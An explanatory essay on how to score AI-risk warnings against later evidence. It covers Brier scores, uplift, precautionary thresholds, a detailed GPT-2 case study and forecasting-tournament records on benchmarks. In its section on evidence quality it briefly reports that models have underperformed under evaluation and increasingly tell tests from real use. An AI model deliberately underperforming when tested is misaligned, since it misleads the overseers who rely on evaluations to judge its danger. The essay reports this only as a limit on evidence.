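# Why warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and later evidence diverge, and how to test the causes

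## What it means for a warning and the evidence to diverge

Scientists, AI companies, governments and professional forecasters publish forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities and the damage that may follow. Some of these forecasts can now be compared with evidence, and in biology they have both underestimated and overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked specialists and experienced generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this only after 2030, but the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different group how many novices in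 a trial would complete a set of laboratory tasks. The specialists' median answers were 20 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The trial, described by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that 6.6 percent completed the tasks without AI and 5.2 percent with it.

People in the same field underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. These results do not contradict each other, because a system's test score and a novice's success with that system are different quantities. In much of the public argument about whether AI warnings were "right", people conflate such quantities.

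### The basic terms

Here, a warning is a public statement that an AI system has, or will have, a capability that could cause serious harm. A capability is something a system can do under test, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. Testers have to draw it out with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time, a process they call elicitation. (Survey researchers use the same word for drawing out what a person believes.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review by over 100 experts of the evidence published before December 2025. It points out that performance depends heavily on the exact test examples and prompt. It is therefore hard to prove with much confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

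Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, so measuring it always requires a baseline. If 40 percent of novices succeed with AI, the uplift could be large or zero, depending on how many would have succeeded with an ordinary search engine. A system's own score isn't enough to determine uplift either. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with it.

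Realised harm is damage that has occurred in the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did so. Because that total includes near misses, it is not a count of realised harm.

### Can do, will use, will harm

A typical warning makes up to three claims: that a system can do X, that people will use it for X, and that harm Y will follow. Each can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A test can settle whether a system can write working attack code. Criminals' use of the system depends on what other tools they have, and the damage from their attacks also depends on their targets' defences.

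*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a capability's first existence, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and staff checked and revised it.) The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, although software spreads much faster than wiring. Forecasts also depend on which stage is being predicted. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines. Differences in wording probably account for some of that gap, but it would be misleading to quote either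 date as "when experts expect human-level AI".

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows that an AI capability can be dangerous and still be unlikely to cause harm in a given year. The paper uses historical cases and expert judgement to convert test results into a probability of harm. Suppose that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. In the model, that is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, a very serious risk. Yet any given year would still be far more likely than not to pass without such an epidemic. The estimates are highly uncertain, but even if they were far off,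 a year without an epidemic would not refute the claim that the capability exists.

Forecasters handle chains like this with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists on the test. The second estimate doesn't include how likely AI was to match them. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about when AI will gain a capability and right about its effect on the risk, or the reverse.

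### How to score a forecast

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 80 percent was right or wrong, because the forecaster expects such events not to happen one time in five. Scoring forecasts requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. It also requires resolution, which means deciding how a question came out by criteria fixed in advance. The prediction "AI will rival virologists" cannot be resolved unless it is made more specific, for example as "AI will outscore the best of five teams of virologists on this test."

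The usual rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose three people each answer five questions about whether an AI system will pass a certain test by December, and four of the five resolve "yes".

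| Probability stated every time | Score on each "yes" | Score on the "no" | Average over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The person who said 80 percent does best. That person is also well calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the events occurred, which was 80 percent of the time. But on the one question where the answer was "no", the same person scores 0.64, far worse than the person who said 50 percent. Anyone who judged the forecasters by that question alone would choose the wrong person to listen to next time.

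Forecasting skill also involves more than calibration. A forecaster who said 95 percent on the four questions that resolved "yes" and 10 percent on the one that resolved "no" would have had an average squared error of 0.004, because they could tell the cases apart.

The method works poorly for rare catastrophes. The two epidemic probabilities above, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, differ fivefold, but if no such epidemic occurs in the year in question, they score 0.000009 and 0.000225, which hardly separates the forecasters. Claims about capabilities are much easier to score than claims about catastrophic harm, because a test can resolve them within months. A record built mostly on capability claims is therefore rather weak evidence of how well someone judges catastrophic harm.

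### How firm the evidence is

Scoring a warning requires knowing the outcome, which for AI capabilities is often unknown or uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems tend to do well in tests before release but less well under real conditions. Many models may have seen the test questions during training, and the tests tend to consist of short, tidy tasks. Both problems make systems look more capable than they are.

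Evaluations could also miss a dangerous ability, because models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and they now distinguish tests from real use more often. For biological and chemical risks in particular, Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger.

Evidence on uplift is even more limited. Laws and treaties restrict experiments on weapons, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. One study found that AI gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and newer models soon overtook the ones they tested. A forecast that seems wrong when judged against one such study may therefore seem more accurate when judged against the next.

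This uncertainty has shaped the warnings. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, while noting that its tests had not found definitive evidence of the capability. When a company says it cannot rule out a risk, it is describing the limits of its own knowledge. A later finding that the model gave no such help would not show that the statement was false, though it would be relevant to whether the precaution was worthwhile.

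### Why a forecast misses

Once a miss is reasonably well established, there are three main explanations to test, and each has everyday examples. A builder promises a kitchen in six weeks, and it takes twelve.

Perhaps the previous owner knew that the joists were rotten and told nobody. In that case, the builder reasoned well from what he could see, and his error came from missing information. The rot lay outside his information set, which is everything that a forecaster could have known on the day of the forecast. Outsiders who make forecasts about AI are often in this position. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves, and that the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than those the public can use.

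Or perhaps the builder's last ten kitchens had each taken about twelve weeks, but he still expected this one to go smoothly. That would be cognitive bias, a systematic error in judging the information one has. People also misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced software developers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

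The builder may instead have expected twelve weeks all along and said six to win the job. This is incentive distortion, a gap between what people believe and what they say, caused by what they stand to gain or lose. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Incentives can also distort prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Sarma and colleagues warn that participants with stakes in AI companies may manipulate prices to influence the narrative about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

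Bias and incentive distortion are easy to confuse because an incentive can change what someone believes. If the builder wants the job so badly that he comes to believe his six-week estimate, he is sincere, so his error is bias by the definition above. He would give the same wrong answer if asked in strict confidence.

Noise can also be mistaken for any of these causes. Noise is unsystematic scatter in judgements that should agree, as when two estimators at the same firm look at the same drawings for a kitchen and one quotes six weeks while the other quotes ten. Bias pushes errors in one direction, while noise scatters them, so a single kitchen that finishes late can't show which caused the error. Answers in the AI surveys also vary widely. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent,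 a 200-fold range. Not all of that variation is noise, since the respondents had different backgrounds and may have known different things.

A forecast fails through bad luck when nobody could have known, on the day it was made, what would make it wrong. For example, a storm closes the port and the cabinets arrive six weeks late. If the information was available to someone that day, the cause is missing information instead.

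A warning of harm can also fail to come true because people heed it. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought that the yearly epidemic risk would rise to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They put it at only 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If governments and companies took those steps, the absence of an epidemic would be weak evidence against the original warning.

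### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts, such as virologists or security researchers, know the subject but seldom have a record of scored predictions. Superforecasters are generalists who did best in past forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitical questions, and they usually lack deep technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting subject knowledge against forecasting skill in predictions about the arrival of human-level AI. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many of those predictions, however, were informal and had vague targets. Pooled forecasts on open platforms such as Metaculus have been well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions.

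Company staff have the best access to unreleased systems and internal test results, but they also have the most to gain or lose from what they say, so their statements are the hardest for outsiders to interpret. The public answers opinion polls, and a self-selected part of it forecasts on open platforms. Most people learn about AI from the other groups, so agreement between the public and the experts is weaker confirmation than it seems. Agreement among specialists calls for the same caution, because forecasters and AI laboratory staff share social networks and can make the same mistake.

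### Why the cause matters

A remedy won't help if it addresses the wrong cause of the divergence. If forecasters lacked information, the remedy is disclosure, which means developers would have to publish more of their test results or at least show them to someone outside. Several jurisdictions have begun to require transparency and incident reports, though Bengio and colleagues consider the rules too recent to judge how useful they will be. But disclosure would not have helped the builder, who already knew that ten earlier kitchens had finished late. If forecasters were biased, the remedy is to elicit their beliefs better, for instance by asking them for past rates before they give an estimate, or by wording the same question in two ways to see whether the answer changes.

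Neither remedy helps much if the forecaster believes one thing and says another. Incentive problems call for checks by people who do not depend on the company whose systems they assess. Sarma and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. OpenAI may have obtained the score honestly, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

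Noise is easier to reduce, since averaging many independent forecasts cancels much of it, though any shared bias remains. Bad luck requires no correction. If an institution punishes forecasters for the one time in five that an event they correctly gave an 80 percent chance doesn't happen, it will mostly teach them to say 50 percent.

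## Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked

Explaining why a warning was wrong requires first establishing what it claimed. Calculating a Brier score requires a probability and an outcome, but most public warnings give no probability and describe the outcome loosely. An evaluator has to fill those gaps, and their choices can determine whether the warning is judged right or wrong.

The procedure has four steps:

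1. Find the original wording, including its qualifications. A news report or a critic's summary is not a substitute.
2. Record the date, the system, the actor who would do the harm, the harm itself, the deadline and the implied probability. If the forecaster left one of these out, write "not stated".
3. Write the resolution criteria: which observations would count as a yes or a no, and where someone would look for them.
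4. Ask a person who doesn't know the outcome whether the criteria are a fair reading of the wording.

If the wording supports more than one claim, each claim needs its own criteria.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 is a good case to practise on because the company published its reasons, spent nine months looking for misuse and then released the model. GPT-2 produced text by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it learned to do from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI initially withheld that version and released a much smaller one.

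The original wording is in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company listed four malicious uses that it could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It said it was withholding the model because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. But it called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

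| Item to record | What OpenAI stated in February 2019 |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 February 2019 |
| System | GPT-2 in some passages, "large language models" in others |
| Actor | "Malicious actors", some of them political; skill and resources not stated |
| Harm | Four kinds of misuse "at scale"; amount of damage not stated |
| Deadline | Not stated (the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months) |
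| Probability | Not stated |

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted the next day on the site of the research group fast.ai, stays close to this wording. It describes the concern as one about scale and the time people would need to prepare, and notes that OpenAI did not claim to be confident.

Most of the public heard that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not occur in OpenAI's post. The Independent ran the story as *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and Robitzski (2019) had a similar headline, *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*. The phrase made OpenAI sound certain, and made its concern about a class of technology sound like a judgement on one model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they had not meant journalists to think that GPT-2 was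 known to be dangerous. They were not sure that it was safe, and they were more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI, whose email to journalists had mixed news of one system with a discussion of the ethics of releasing any such system.

The stronger version is still repeated. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 article comparing the GPT-2 episode with Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos Preview model, presents "too dangerous to release" as a quotation from OpenAI. An evaluator who started from that article would be scoring a claim that OpenAI did not make in its announcement.

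### What happened next

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company used the delay to give outside researchers access to the larger versions and to monitor online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns.

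The research mostly confirmed that the model had the abilities OpenAI was worried about. In its August follow-up, OpenAI cited a survey in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist writing from four ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

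There was much less evidence of actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought". They did not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who rarely discuss their plans in public.

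The lack of evidence continued after the full release. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported no successful deployments by low- or mid-skill actors since the initial discussion of GPT-2. The professional threat analysts OpenAI consulted had seen no discernible change in the operations of the most capable groups. OpenAI was checking its own warning in both reports, and monitoring forums is a poor way to find people who keep quiet. Still, the searches would probably have turned up a popular spam tool built on GPT-2.

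Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Five years after the announcement, he wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every malicious use on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The effects had also been less significant than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been mass-producing low-grade content to make money online, which was not on the list.

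Clark attributes part of the error to how he and his colleagues imagined the threat. They asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but few groups had comparable skill and money. Misuse spread once simple interfaces let almost anyone use the technology. The 2019 report had already identified an easy public interface as a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict.

### The verdict depends on the claim

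The Decoder's article says the feared harms never materialised, while Clark says everything on the list happened. Both can be right, because the article is about GPT-2 in November 2019 and Clark is talking about language models in general over five years.

| Claim drawn from the warning | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 can write text that many readers find credible | Yes, in surveys from 2019 |
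| People will misuse GPT-2 itself at scale by November 2019 | No sign of it, although skilled groups were hard to observe |
| Less skilled actors will put GPT-2 or similar models to malicious use by May 2020 | No successful case found |
| People will misuse language models in all four ways by June 2024 | Yes, according to Clark |
| That misuse will do severe damage by June 2024 | No, in Clark's judgement, though he gives no measure of severity |

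An evaluator can therefore make OpenAI look foolish or far-sighted, without misreporting any facts, by choosing which claim to test. The right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The claim about language models in general is the fairer test of how well OpenAI understood where the technology was heading, since its text repeatedly refers to the whole class. That claim needs a deadline, though, because a prediction that something will happen eventually can never be proven wrong.

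The decision to withhold GPT-2 has to be judged on a narrower claim, that serious misuse of this model was likely during the months of delay. Withholding could only delay access, because determined people could copy the model once training became cheap enough. Clark cites a rough public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the later figure at about $20.

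The missing probability matters just as much. Suppose the claim that people would misuse GPT-2 at scale by November 2019 resolves "no". Reading "too dangerous to release" as a 90 percent forecast gives a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible, while reading OpenAI's own hesitant wording as 5 percent gives 0.0025. No rule for converting the wording into a number can show which reading is correct, so a careful evaluator would report the range or decline to give a score.

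### What "cannot rule out" asserts

AI companies have since adopted more formal precautionary language, such as the 2025 statements that they could not rule out their models helping novices make weapons. A company that says this is claiming that its evidence does not show the probability of harm to be below the level it considers acceptable.

Such a statement can be correct even when every test result is reassuring. Suppose 30 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task with AI help, and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is still 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent, so by the usual statistical standard the trial is compatible with nearly one novice in ten succeeding. If the company's limit was 1 percent, it would need about 300 consecutive failures to rule out a higher rate.

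To check a precautionary statement, an evaluator needs to know what level of risk would have counted as "ruled out" and whether the evidence available when the company made the statement left the risk above that level. The statement would be wrong if the company already had results that ruled out the risk. If the company never names a level, the statement conveys almost no information, because hardly any risk can be ruled out completely.

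### When a low probability justifies a warning

How low a probability is worth acting on depends on the stakes. Meteorologists use a simple cost-loss model for decisions such as whether to grit the roads before a possible frost, and the same reasoning applies here. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss if the harm occurs without it, and *p* the probability of the harm. Assume for now that the precaution works perfectly. Acting costs *C* for certain, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

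*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a warning reliably triggers the precaution, *C*/*L* is also the threshold for issuing the warning. When the loss is 20 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Of every 20 warnings issued at exactly that probability, 19 will on average be false alarms, even though the forecaster has made no error. The 20 precautions cost 20*C*, and the one disaster they prevent would also have cost 20*C*, so the policy breaks even. At a probability of 10 percent, nine warnings in ten are still false alarms, but the precautions prevent twice as much damage as they cost.

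A run of false alarms is weak evidence against someone who warns of harms they consider unlikely. If each of 20 independent warnings has a 5 percent chance of coming true, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only after 59 consecutive false alarms. But a forecaster who told the public that harm was likely, while privately thinking it 5 percent likely, misinformed them even if the precaution was sensible.

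Most precautions work only partly. If a precaution prevents a fraction *e* of the expected loss, the condition becomes

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If *C* and *L* stay the same but the precaution is only one-quarter effective, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 percent. Limited effectiveness was the weak point of OpenAI's decision. By August 2019 the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could so easily reproduce the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Clark suspects that withholding the model even prompted some of the replications, since people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. But *C* was also fairly low, since the precaution was a nine-month delay. Nobody has published estimates of *C*, *L* and *e* for GPT-2, so we can't use the formula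 to determine whether OpenAI was right. It does show what the two sides would have to estimate, and that the later absence of misuse doesn't settle the question.

### How the evaluation itself goes wrong

Vague wording is the most common problem. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, with nothing like a rigorous assessment. Clark partly agrees, noting that the company had studied how synthetic news compared with real news but had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonation. When a warning is this vague, an evaluator can write one strict set of criteria and one lenient set. If the result depends on which set is used, the warning was too vague to resolve.

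Thresholds can also shift after the evidence arrives, as OpenAI's use of the credibility surveys shows. In August 2019 the company wrote that the survey results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a further survey, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but the first concerns how credible the text was and the second how much a further release would add. OpenAI had not announced beforehand which comparison would count, or what score would stop the release. In August it had said only that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plans, so outsiders could not tell whether the Middlebury propaganda result should have changed them.

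Evaluators who know the outcome can also be affected by hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. Readers who had been told an ending tended to give it a higher probability than readers who had been told none. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

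Someone who knows that GPT-2 proved harmless may likewise feel that this was obvious in February 2019, while someone who has spent years deleting machine-written spam may find the warning prescient. Trying hard to be fair does not reliably remove this bias, so the fourth step of the procedure calls for a reviewer who does not know the outcome. Such a reviewer is hard to find for a case as famous as GPT-2. One workaround is to remove the names and dates and describe the system using only what people could have known when the warning was issued. A better one is to write the criteria before the outcome is known.

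An evaluator who judges every case fairly can still get a misleading result from the choice of cases. GPT-2 is famous partly because so many people mocked the decision to withhold the full model at first, while people seldom write about accurate, unexciting warnings years later. Suppose that 30 of 100 warnings fail, but 9 of the 10 that people remember are failures. A study of the remembered cases would find a failure rate of 90 percent. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the cases before looking at any outcomes, for example by taking every misuse warning in certain companies' launch documents over a given period. GPT-2 can illustrate the method, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI warnings fail.

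### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

When people heed a warning and no harm follows, the warning may have been mistaken or the precautions may have worked, so the lack of harm is only weak evidence against the warning. Suppose an evaluator thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. A real danger has a 40 percent chance of causing harm within a year without precautions and a 4 percent chance with them, while an imaginary one causes no harm. After a year without harm, the probability that the danger is real should fall from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 38 percent, if no precautions were taken, but only to 0.96/(0.96 + 1), or about 49 percent, if they were.

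Conditional forecasts help if people make them before anyone decides whether to take the precaution. The forecaster gives one probability of harm with the precaution and another without it, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about epidemic risk with and without safeguards. Only one of the two can be scored, because only one of the conditions will occur. But together they show how much difference the forecaster expected the precaution to make. A forecaster who said 5 percent without it and 4 percent with it can hardly claim, after a year without harm, that it prevented a disaster.

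When a precaution was taken, the probability of harm without it has to be checked indirectly, by finding a similar case in which nobody took the precaution. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2. It came out in August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. Both models were then public, and OpenAI's monitoring had still found no successful misuse by less skilled actors when the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. This makes it unlikely that withholding the largest version prevented such misuse before November 2019.

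The comparison is imperfect because a student replica probably attracted less attention than an official release would have. The warning may also have made readers and online platforms more alert, which would have continued to protect them after November. But it may have briefly increased interest in misuse too, since Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early forum discussions of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement.

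## Measuring how far forecasts missed, and in which direction

OpenAI put no number on its GPT-2 warning, so nobody can calculate how far off it was. Forecasting tournaments and surveys avoid this problem, because participants commit to numbers and the organisers set the resolution criteria in advance. Enough of their AI questions have now resolved to provide a record of forecast accuracy, but most of it concerns test scores and other things that are easy to count, and very little concerns harm.

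The Brier score measures the size of an error but not its direction, because squaring removes the sign. Where people forecast a quantity, such as a test score, we can recover the direction by comparing the gain that occurred with the gain they expected. If *s* is the starting value, *f* the forecast and *o* the outcome, then

progress ratio = (*o* − *s*) / (*f* − *s*)

Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a test today, forecasters expect 40 percent in a year, and the score reaches 50 percent. Dividing the actual gain of 30 points by the expected gain of 20 gives a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above 1 means forecasters expected too little change, and a ratio below 1 means they expected too much.

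### Forecasts of test scores

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

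| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

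A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50 percent on this measure, not 100. The probabilities presumably cover the observed score or anything higher, or for the Olympiad the observed date or anything earlier, and results should land in the upper half of a well-calibrated forecast about as often as in the lower half. Both groups averaged less than 50 percent, and the superforecasters were much further below it.

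Contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on tests such as MATH were at the extreme high end of what forecasters had expected. Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margin and still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. MATH was used in both the contests and the tournament, so the two records partly reflect the same surprise.

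People who follow AI closely did better on a later set of questions. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and their views were far from typical. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column shows the progress ratio calculated from those figures.

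| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

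Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The clear miss was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. The ratios are less precise than they look. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised several of the starting scores. The SWE-bench ratio drops to 0.6 if measured from o3's 71.7 percent. A July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks partway through the year. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

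Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, an average of 77 percent of the ranges contained it, so as a group these respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They did worst on company revenue, where only 58 percent of the ranges contained the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The *Wave 2* (2025) report drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's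 GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 will be at least 33 percent.

The test set had only 15 problems, so a few extra correct answers can look like four years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14 percent would have meant about two. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one model gets lucky is higher when several companies submit them. A commenter on the institute's post wrote that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, covering three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had collectively solved. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question concerned the best single score, but the gain in ability was smaller than the jump in the score suggests.

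In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates the longest software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and gave the experts' forecast a progress ratio of 0.8 with more than seven months left. The experts' forecast will prove too low unless progress on this measure nearly stops.

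### A forecast that ran too fast

Some forecasts overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding in 2027 and develops into superintelligence, far beyond human ability, later that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was among the slowest. The scenario had the top score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best result they found was 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

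The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gives 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and they did not want it to dominate the grade. That is sensible, but the same evidence could support any verdict from "about two-thirds speed" to "slightly slow" depending on the weights, so the resolution criteria should specify them.

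Their grade for the length of coding tasks shows why an evaluator should start from the original wording. METR's measure advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published. The published curve was faster because the graph contained an error, and it was the only one readers could see in 2025.

Another review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called the same SWE-bench forecast "remarkably close". It cited a score of 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 and treated the delay as minor. It also gave Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, a score of 80 percent, while Lifland and Kokotajlo gave it 74.5 percent. The difference is probably because companies often publish a second, higher score, for which the model makes several attempts and selects the best. Both reviews report the scores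 accurately, but they used different rules for how late a result could arrive and how close it had to be to the forecast.

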